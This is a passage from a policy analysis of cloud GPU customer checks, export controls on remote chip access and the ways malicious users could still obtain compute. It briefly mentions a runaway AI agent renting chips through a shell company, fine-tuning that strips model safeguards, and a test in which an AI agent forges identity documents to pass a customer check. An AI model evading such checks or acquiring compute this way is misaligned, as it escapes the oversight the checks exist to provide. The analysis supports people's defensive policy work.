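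Confidential computing may spread faster if providers turn it on by default than if they sell it to each customer separately. Lugani and Haridas report that Google Ads now uses it automatically when advertisers upload customer lists, so the advertisers don't have to choose it or even know what it is.

### What a provider gains and loses by checking

A provider has some selfish reasons to check customers. It wants to avoid stolen payment cards and unpaid bills, and to stop one customer from attacking another on the same machine. To avoid payment problems, it only needs to know that the payment is good, so this check doesn't exclude criminals who pay on time.

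Lost sales could cost a provider more than the $39 identity check. At $2.74 an hour each, eight H100s bring in about $3,700 a week. If one in twenty honest applicants for a week-long rental of that size gives up because of the forms, the provider loses an average of $184 in revenue per applicant, nearly five times the cost of the check.

The provider loses that money during a glut, when the chips stand idle, but not during a shortage, when another customer takes them. EconoTimes reports that H100 rents rose 4.6% in the month to mid-October 2026 and were rising again in late November. Checks are therefore relatively cheap to introduce now, and providers that wait for a glut will find them harder to afford.

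The public benefit of checking customers doesn't appear in the provider's accounts. Suppose one customer in 100,000 would use rented machines to do $10 million of harm to strangers, an average of $100 per customer. If a check costing $39 per customer stops half of these people, it prevents $50 of harm per customer. Society gains a net $11 per customer, but the provider is $39 worse off.

The check prevents less harm if malicious users can rent from another provider. If more than about a fifth of the users it stops do so and cause the same harm, the harm prevented falls below $39. A provider that is the only one checking may therefore spend money for little public benefit while cheaper rivals take the customers it refused. If every provider checks, this disadvantage disappears, which gives large providers a reason to prefer a common rule to a voluntary standard.

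### Two pitches for moving personal GPUs to the cloud

Both pitches offer people convenience, with security as a by-product. One is for a laptop that is only a remote desktop. The computing happens in a data centre, and the laptop shows a video of the screen. It could be light and cheap, with a long battery life, and its owner could use several powerful GPUs as if they were inside it. The security benefit is that fewer GPUs would be in private hands. AI laboratories might also like such laptops for their own staff.

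Remote desktops annoy users when the network stalls and the mouse and keyboard stop responding. The proposed remedy is to use several Wi-Fi and mobile connections at once through Multipath TCP, a standard for spreading one connection over several networks. A first version would need only a plug-in device with several SIM cards and suitable software.

Connecting through more than one network would help when one fails, but it can't shorten the distance to the data centre, which also causes delay. The remote-desktop laptop's video stream would use 10 to 20 megabits a second, according to the pitch. At the higher rate, an eight-hour day uses 72 gigabytes, which could be expensive on a mobile connection. Programmers can more simply run their code on a remote server and their web browser on a cheap laptop. The remote-desktop laptop would reduce the number of GPUs in private hands only if its buyers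 would otherwise have bought a powerful computer.

The pseudonymous blogger melonusk proposes replacing people's graphics cards with cards in a cloud. Owners could play demanding games on a phone and earn $30 to $1,500 a month while the cloud provider rented out their card. The provider would check every AI model before running it and could take a commission of up to 30% on models sold through its app store.

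The income figure assumes that the owner uses the card for two hours a day and that somebody pays for it during the other 22. Over 30 days that is 660 hours, which bring in $33 at $0.05 an hour and $1,584 at $2.40. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* gives the lowest rents listed in September 2026 for three of Nvidia's gaming cards:

| Gaming card | Lowest listed rent per hour | Monthly income at 22 paid hours a day | Monthly income at 8 paid hours a day |
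|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | $0.027 | $18 | $6 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.060 | $40 | $14 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.138 | $91 | $33 |

These are the cheapest listings, so many owners ask for more. In November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* showed typical rents 45% and 72% above the lowest for two versions of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Even at double the lowest rent, an RTX 4090 rented for 22 hours a day would earn only about $80 a month. The more expensive version of the RTX PRO 6000 would earn about $960 at its typical rent. The $1,500 figure is realistic only for a data-centre chip such as the H100, which very few gamers own.

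All these figures are before costs. An RTX 4090 can draw about 450 watts, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost nearly 7 cents an hour, more than the card's lowest listed rent. A good gaming card that is nearly always rented could earn the low end of melonusk's range, but the owner might keep little or none of it.

The estimate of the company's own profit has a similar problem. It assumes that 1% of the 50 million Americans with separate graphics cards sign up and that each card earns the company $34 a month in profit, which comes to over $2 billion in ten years. But $34 is about the whole monthly rent of a card at $0.05 an hour, which leaves almost nothing to pay for owners, electricity or buildings.

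A cloud company could more plausibly make money by buying fewer cards than it has customers. If no more than a quarter of its customers ever play at once, 25 cards can serve 100 people. The company would then have fewer idle cards to rent out, so it couldn't also pay every customer for 22 hours a day.

Moving cards to a cloud would protect them from the malware that infects home computers, which is melonusk's main concern. It would also make cards that nobody could rent before available for most of the day. If the cloud's checks are weak, malicious users could get more compute than they had when the cards were in people's homes.

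### Policies that could make checks pay

Governments can attach conditions to benefits that providers want. Heim and colleagues mention a precedent from banking, where American firms need a charter to accept federally insured deposits. Governments could offer compute providers several benefits on similar terms.

Procurement is probably the easiest incentive to start with, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases. A provider could respond by building a separate secure cloud for government work and leaving the rest of its business unchanged, so the contract would have to require customer checks across the whole company. Hyperscalers have the most government work to lose, while many smaller GPU clouds have none. Governments could reach some of these smaller providers by giving researchers computing credits that work only with secured providers.

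**Liability** would make providers pay for some of the harm they now ignore. In the example above, the average customer does $100 of harm to strangers. If the provider had to pay for all of it, a $39 check that prevents $50 of harm would save it money. In practice, victims would have to show which machines the attacker used and that a proper check would have stopped the attack. Courts could presume that a provider without usage records was at fault, and a provider that met the standard could be protected from most claims.

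Small sellers could still go bankrupt before paying damages, so liability would work better if they had to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how sellers check their customers and to charge careless sellers more. But they would have little past data for setting prices, and a software flaw shared by many clouds could bring claims from all of them at once. Insurers would probably limit their cover for such events, leaving the government or the victims to bear the remaining losses.

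**Faster permits** could be very valuable to providers and cost the public little. At $2.74 an hour per GPU, a fully rented cluster of 10,000 H100s earns about $20 million a month, so opening three months earlier brings in $60 million sooner. By comparison, the Commerce Department's highest estimate for the entire industry's identity checks was $171.7 million a year. A permit is hard to withdraw once a building is running, so the provider should have to pass regular inspections or pay a penalty. The faster process would also have to keep the safety and environmental reviews that make permits worthwhile.

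**Subsidies** would achieve the most per dollar if they paid for customer checks. Covering Google's surcharge for confidential computing on a million H100s, about a twentieth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, would cost $9.6 billion a year at list prices. That money would mostly buy protection that banks and hospitals already have reason to buy themselves. Subsidising new data centres has a different drawback, since increasing the total supply of compute could make more of it available to malicious users.

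A marketplace that rents out other people's gaming cards for a few cents an hour would be the hardest provider to persuade to sell secured compute. It builds no data centres and probably has no government customers. Even a subsidised check could drive away people who want a card for one evening. Liability would affect the marketplace only if it had assets that a court could reach.

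## Rules that tie chips to approved data centres and customers

Export law gives the American government more power over compute providers than subsidies or purchasing do. Nvidia and its rivals need a licence to ship their best AI chips to many countries, and the government can attach conditions about who runs the chips and who rents them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles these licences, has tried several ways of using this power since 2024.

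### Renting compared with selling

In December 2023 Heim and Egan advised BIS to treat rented compute differently from exported chips, because a government keeps far more control over a rental:

| What the government wants to control | Exported chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Only the first destination, not later resale | Provider can refuse customers by country, if it checks them properly |
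| User | Known only at the time of sale | Provider can keep checking |
| Purpose | Unknown once the chip is sold | Amount of use suggests the scale of the project |
| Later changes | No way to stop the chip, though the government can punish illegal resale | Provider can cut off access at any time |

A handful of advanced chips would add little to what China already has, but a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into a large cluster. Export controls therefore have to cover small sales as well as large ones. When chips are rented instead, the provider can see each customer's total use and restrict the largest customers without restricting the rest.

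Heim and Egan opposed a general ban on renting compute to Chinese customers. They wanted American providers to refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Under their proposal, other Chinese customers could keep renting until a serious danger appeared, and the government could then cut off access quickly. They argued that an immediate ban would take business from American cloud providers, encourage China to develop its own chips and send customers to countries with weaker rules.

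This plan depends on noticing the danger in time. Heim and Egan expected American developers to build the next generation of models first and report their safety tests to the government, as the since-revoked Executive Order 14110 required. Cutting off a customer's access to chips also doesn't take away a model it has already trained if it has downloaded the weights.

### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

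BIS began in October 2024 with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which let data centres apply for advance approval if they were in countries to which chip exports needed a licence. An approved data centre could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided it met security conditions. This gave operators faster, more certain access to chips and let BIS examine the operators before any chips arrived.

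The AI Diffusion Rule extended this idea to almost the whole world in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips, or the unpublished weights of the most advanced American models, to any country. BIS would judge each application by the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the recipient accepted.

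BIS said it covered every country mainly because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places without controls, and because there was some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally. The rule included exceptions because BIS accepted that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips to benefit from AI, and that American developers might need to build clusters abroad. ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for 18 allies and partners, one for companies that develop, produce or store chips, and one for small amounts of compute. The last two did not apply to countries under an American arms embargo.

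The rule created two kinds of approved operator. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become "universal" validated end users, which let them build data centres in many countries under a single approval. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which covered one host country. Baseline security duties would begin on January 15, 2026, eight months later than most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

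Approval came with limits on quantity. Each country outside the allied group had a compute allocation, and chips sent there under ordinary licences counted against it. According to BIS guidance, a company with national status would instead get its own allocation, separate from the country's. Chips sent to universal operators didn't count against the country's allocation either, but each of these operators could place only a limited share of its compute in each group of countries.

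A limit on the share of an operator's compute in any one country lets larger operators place more chips there, unlike a fixed limit on the number of chips. If the limit were 10%, for example, a company with a million H100s could place 100,000 of them in Malaysia, while a company with 50,000 could place only 5,000. To place more there, either company would first have to expand elsewhere. This would keep most of the world's largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and it would favour the companies that are already largest.

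This rule came closer to the proposal for secured compute than any other American rule so far. It rewarded providers for better security with more chips, and they stood to lose this benefit if they broke its conditions. BIS also had to decide which company should be responsible for a data centre when different firms owned the building, owned the chips and secured the network. It advised that the owner of the chips should apply.

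### Why the rule never took effect

The compliance date was May 15, 2025, but BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American partners and allies protested. Countries outside the group of 18 had no part in setting the limit on their AI industries, and chipmakers stood to lose any sales above it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, accepted in its comments that export controls are important for national security, so the argument was about how to design them.

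BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce it. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which of the rule's provisions still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement also made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain chips through their operations abroad. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Its guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, and nobody knew how many they had.

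The government had also begun to allow some direct sales to China. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a seller of chips such as the H200 could ship to China and Macau at most half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This condition is meant to recover some of the control that a provider has when it rents out chips, but it relies on a buyer whom American inspectors can't easily visit, and nobody in the United States can switch the chips off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the licensing terms as ambiguous and hard to enforce.

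In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, American export law hardly restricted cloud computing. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in a country even if shipping those chips there would have required a licence.

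Chinese companies made wide and legal use of this. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

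BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comment open until January 19, 2027. It controls chip exports rather than the rental of compute. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

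A data centre may also need a licence if it later changes its customers. For example, an operator in Norway that bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks would have to apply for one to rent half of them to a Chinese AI company in 2027, even though the original export was legal. Someone who bought the chips second-hand would also have to apply. The rule still covers an American chip built into a foreign-made server, although BIS's ordinary exemption for small amounts of American content may exempt other foreign-made goods.

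Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters most to operators that want to buy more chips. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, so many operators will have to ask BIS to approve deals they can't easily leave.

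Under one exemption based on purpose, Chinese companies can still rent any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS doesn't consider these systems a comparable threat.

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Chips for companies with an American parent are exempt if the companies involved report on them. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

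The exemption for American companies will probably shift compute towards the hyperscalers, because Amazon can put chips in Malaysia by filing reports, while a Malaysian rival has to wait for a licence. If hyperscalers meet the standard for secured compute and their rivals don't, the shift raises *c*, the secured share of the world's compute. But the exemption depends only on where the parent company is based and on filing the reports, so an American GPU cloud with poor security qualifies as easily as Amazon does.

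### What 12 million TPP means

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the result is the same. The threshold therefore equals:

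12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The table compares some rentals with it. Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so counting them as H100s gives a minimum.

| Rental | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 0.13 million | 1% |
| 100 H100s | 1.6 million | 13% |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | At least 36 million | At least 3 times |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | At least 237 million | At least 19 times |

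The threshold is low for frontier training. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about fifteen months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4, and more than twelve years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models. By the estimate used earlier for 1,000 H100s, 760 could run more than twenty copies of a large model all day. Renting them at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $18 million a year.

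TPP measures a rate, so the threshold depends on how many chips the customers can use at once, not how long they keep them. An operator can check it from its list of machines without estimating how many operations anyone runs. But 1,000 chips rented for a weekend exceed the limit, while 700 rented for five years do not.

Operators have to count compute across "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. If three linked sites each rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers, each site is well below the threshold, but together they reach 14 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

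How to count several customers is less clear, because BIS refers in some places to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". If eight unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one building, their total is 12.7 million TPP, but no single firm is near the limit. A cautious operator would use the total. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to add up compute as points on which companies should comment.

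The limit also applies to each operator separately, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers without any provider exceeding it. Training one model across the sites over slow links would be less efficient, but the developer could run separate copies of a finished model at each site without that loss.

### What providers now have to know

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. Without that duty, a licence requirement that depends on knowledge would reward sellers for not asking. To comply, a provider with advanced chips needs to find out:

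- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies
- who uses the compute in the end, since indirect access through a reseller counts too
- how much compute these customers can use at all linked sites
- whether a customer that claims the exemption really runs a recommender system.

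Parent companies are easier to trace than the individuals behind a small firm, at least when the parent is as well known as Alibaba. Checking what a customer uses the chips for is harder. A customer might rent 5,000 chips for shopping recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. Recommender systems are also neural networks, and none of the recent detection experiments tested whether a provider could tell them from other AI work by power use or network traffic. The provider would have to take the customer's word, inspect the customer's software or ask for attested proof.

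These requirements apply even to providers that are outside the United States and have never dealt with BIS. They are narrower than the Commerce Department's unfinished know-your-customer rule, which would have required checks on every foreign customer of American clouds, but unlike that rule, they are in force.

### Support and criticism

The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The basic argument for the rule is that if the United States won't sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company might do with it, it makes little sense to let the same company use that chip over the internet.

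Some early criticism concerned how the government wrote the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will have to interpret the rule and decide on licences, so unclear drafting could cause long delays.

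The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think those rentals were lawful, and they may resist if BIS now treats the rentals as violations.

Six months before the rule appeared, Tan set out several broader objections to cloud controls, including that they would be hard to enforce. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office had found BIS already stretched by its work on physical exports, so providers would do most of the checking and bear most of the cost. Foreign data centres might then buy Chinese chips to avoid the trouble. This objection is weak for now because Chinese chipmakers have few chips to spare for export, but it will matter more if their production grows.

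China could retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. It also makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Tan adds that the United States can use cloud controls as a threat only once, because Beijing will respond by speeding up its own chip production. Digital controls are technically easy to adjust, as Heim and Egan had argued, but restoring access a year later would not remove the Chinese factories built in the meantime.

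Some analysts doubt that rentals were large enough to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt a frontier model but were far too few to train a new one. This is less true of Tencent's 15,000 B200s, which at 34% utilisation would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven and a half months, even if a B200 were no faster than an H100.

The United States may also lose intelligence if it restricts rentals. American law allows US agencies to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal something about its progress. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. If so, restricting rentals in Malaysia or Japan gives up less information than restricting them in Virginia.

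### Remote access and chip location in Congress

Data centres in the United States seem to be the largest gap in the November rule. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover Nvidia's domestic sales to American companies. A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent from a cloud in the United States. Tan had predicted that Chinese firms would consider this if the government restricted only foreign data centres.

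The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by including remote access in the legal definition of an export. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, wherever the chips were, and seek civil and criminal penalties. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, the House had passed a revised version. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate bill, S. 3519, which still needed a Senate vote. The act would give BIS the power to write the rules, so its effect would depend on the thresholds and exemptions BIS chose.

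Other proposals would check where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer.

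Location verification helps against resale and smuggling but not against remote rental. If a Shanghai company rents a chip in Jakarta and uses it over the internet, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Jakarta.

### Treaties for monitored sites

Some proposals for an international AI treaty would allow AI chips only at sites that inspectors monitor. National export rules restrict where new chips go, but such a treaty would also cover chips that companies already own, including those in the United States. Governments would have to declare their data centres, and owners of scattered machines would have to move them to an approved site or open their own sites to inspection.

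About a fifth of the world's AI compute lies outside the hyperscalers, SpaceX and Chinese companies. Moving it to approved data centres would be expensive, and universities and companies that bought machines for privacy would resist. A treaty could start with new chips instead, which would soon make up most of the world's AI compute if the stock kept growing as fast as it did in 2025.

Inspectors can't visit every office with a server, so the treaty would need to exempt sites below a certain size. A criminal group with eight H100s might never be inspected. Monitoring a site also doesn't involve checking its customers. Inspectors could confirm that all 10,000 chips in a building were present while the operator rented 100 of them to a fraudster.

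### Countries and headquarters, not criminals

The November rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based, how much compute it gets and, in one case, what it does with it. Here is how it would treat some invented customers of a data centre in Europe:

| Customer | H100s rented | Effect of the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company designing medicines | 1,000 | Data centre needs a licence |
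| Chinese online shop recommending products | 5,000 | Exempt |
| Chinese fraud gang, as the only Chinese customer | 8 | None, because it is far below the threshold |
| European fraud gang using a company in Cyprus | 1,000 | None |
| Runaway AI agent using a company in Delaware | 100 | None |

Only the customer designing medicines triggers a licence requirement. This fits the rule's purpose, because BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that it wanted to prevent uses such as weapons development and cyber-espionage by foreign rivals, and it can't easily separate a Chinese company from the Chinese state. The rule therefore lowers *m* substantially only if "malicious users" includes the governments of the listed countries.

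If BIS refused a licence for Tencent's deal, the Japanese provider would have to find other customers for 15,000 chips. During a glut, it might vet customers without a Chinese parent company less carefully, which could help criminals slightly.

The ownership checks could be more useful than the rule that requires them, because a provider that has traced who owns a customer can also compare the owner's name with sanctions and fraud lists with little extra work. BIS decides on licences case by case, so it could require this comparison, or a minimum level of security, from any data centre that applies. These conditions would cover only data centres that need a licence, which excludes a European provider with no Chinese customers.

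## How malicious users could still obtain compute

Even if most providers met the standard for secured compute and their checks worked as designed, a criminal group that one of them refused could still rent from a provider that does not check its customers, buy graphics cards in a shop, or break into the account of a customer who has already passed the checks. The scheme's benefit depends on how much compute a given crime needs and how much of it these other sources can supply.

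### How much hardware each kind of misuse takes

Strong open-weight models now run on machines that anyone can buy. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, and since January 2026 the best have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

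A desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory can run GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from a firm that shrinks models for home use, describes the model as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 at programming. To fit into that memory, the model's weights have to be compressed to about three bits each, and by Unsloth's measure this version keeps 82% of the original's accuracy.

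GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same company, is more worrying. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights in mid-August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, then released them two weeks later. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse at turning them into working attacks.

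The version of GLM-5.3 described in NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) has about 464 gigabytes of weights, so it needs two GB300 GPUs with 252 gigabytes of memory each. The pair's output peaked at 608 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests and fell to 385 with 32. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) describes a larger open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need six GB300s even at four bits per weight.

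Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes more memory than running it, because the chips store several extra values for each weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s. At 34% utilisation, those chips could train the model on 100 million tokens in about two hours. Fine-tuning all of GLM-5.3's weights would take about 150 H100s, but developers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model.

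Training a model from scratch takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand H100s at 34% utilisation would take sixteen weeks to perform that many. At $2.74 per chip-hour, this would cost $7.3 million, not including staff, data and failed experiments.

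A criminal might also want to run many copies of a finished model. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes one machine with eight B200 GPUs serving 90 users of an earlier Z.ai model. If an AI agent uses as much compute as one of those users, 10,000 agents would need about 111 such machines, or nearly 900 GPUs, and busy agents would need more.

| Activity | Hardware | What it makes possible |
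|---|---|---|
| Running a small open-weight model | One gaming GPU | Scam messages and fake profiles |
| Running GLM-5.3 | Two GB300s | Searching software for flaws |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model | Eight H100s for a few hours | Removing safeguards, or specialising a model for fraud |
| Running 10,000 agents at once | About 900 B200s | Fraud or hacking against many victims at once |
| Training a model like GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,000 H100s for sixteen weeks | A capable model that never had safeguards |
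| Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 38,000 H100s for 90 days | Perhaps abilities that open-weight models lack |

Most criminals can download a suitable model, so they need somewhere between one gaming card and a single server.

### Unsecured sellers, private owners and smugglers

Owners other than the five American hyperscalers hold about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. If half of that became secured compute, 2.8 million would remain unsecured, and a group that wanted eight H100s would need one 350,000th of that remainder.

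Most of the remainder isn't for rent, and large customers have often reserved the part that is. This makes little difference to someone who wants one server, but few small or foreign providers have a thousand linked chips free for four months. Renting that many would cost $7.3 million, so even a provider that doesn't care what its customers do will want to know who is paying.

A marketplace that rents out one machine at a time is good enough for running or fine-tuning a model. A customer who rented 125 separate machines with eight chips each would have 1,000 chips. The connections between the machines would be too slow for ordinary training, but the chips could run many copies of a trained model.

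A gaming GPU has little memory, so it suits one person running one model. A group that wanted to run thousands of agents on gaming GPUs would have to buy, house and power hundreds of them.

Smuggled chips mostly go to larger buyers. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A company that got a large share of these chips would have enough to train a frontier model. Ordinary fraud gangs have little reason to buy from smugglers because they can order gaming cards online.

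### Training over the internet

When thousands of people pool their own machines to train a model, there may be no cloud provider to vet them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes these community projects from training runs that a hyperscaler spreads over several of its own sites, where one company is still in charge.

Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training a model across many sites, because the chips normally share their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years over home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. Developers reduce the delay by letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its changes, and by compressing what it sends. In the INTELLECT-1 project,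 the sites trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

Spreading the work across several sites makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to achieve the same result.

By December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a thousandth of the largest frontier runs. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model about as fast as 2,700 H100s would at 34% utilisation. The compute used for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier training has recently grown fivefold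 a year. If the trend held through 2026, the largest internet run would now be around 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 took.

At those rates, training over the internet would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years from late 2025. Epoch AI doubts that the projects can gather enough machines this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, which is too few to train a frontier model.

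Malicious users are more likely to misuse a model published by an ordinary open project than to organise their own training over the internet, because they could hardly ask thousands of strangers to help build a tool for fraud. Epoch AI concludes that open projects of this kind limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres, because rules for those data centres don't reach models small enough to train over the internet.

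### Stolen accounts and front companies

A thief who takes over a customer's account at a secured provider gets access to machines without passing the customer check. Security companies call the theft of access to large language models "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such theft has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks, shops, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

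Criminals also resell this access. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes a service that offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe the service is profitable only because it runs on stolen keys. They linked it to someone who sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

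These customers get answers from finished models, so the developers' safeguards still apply. Other intruders want the chips themselves. SiliconANGLE describes an April case in which an attacker started GPU machines in a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. The attacker also requested higher GPU limits to keep the work going, according to SecurityBrief US. Google says it disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts.

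eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected China-linked hackers installed an open-weight model on machines in clouds they had already broken into. Their requests therefore didn't pass through the AI companies that monitor their own models for misuse. Google suspects a group that had earlier kept access to some research networks for more than a year.

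A thief spending $100,000 a day through a stolen cloud account could rent about 1,500 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour. But one day with 1,500 chips provides only as much compute as four chips do in a year. Heavy use also produces a bill that somebody will notice, so a thief who wants to keep access for months has to use little compute. Stolen accounts are therefore poorly suited to long training runs, though they can support a burst of fraud or a small hidden model. Secured providers can shorten periods of heavy use by setting default spending limits.

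Front companies keep their access to compute longer because they pay their bills. A provider that does only a quick online check would accept a shell company's genuine registration papers, and AI makes it easier to forge any other documents it asks for. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a test in which an AI agent has to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity document to pass a simple customer check. A front company could probably rent a few servers for years, but to rent a thousand chips, it would have to explain to a sales team why a business with no products or history needs them.

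### When a trusted customer's agents attack

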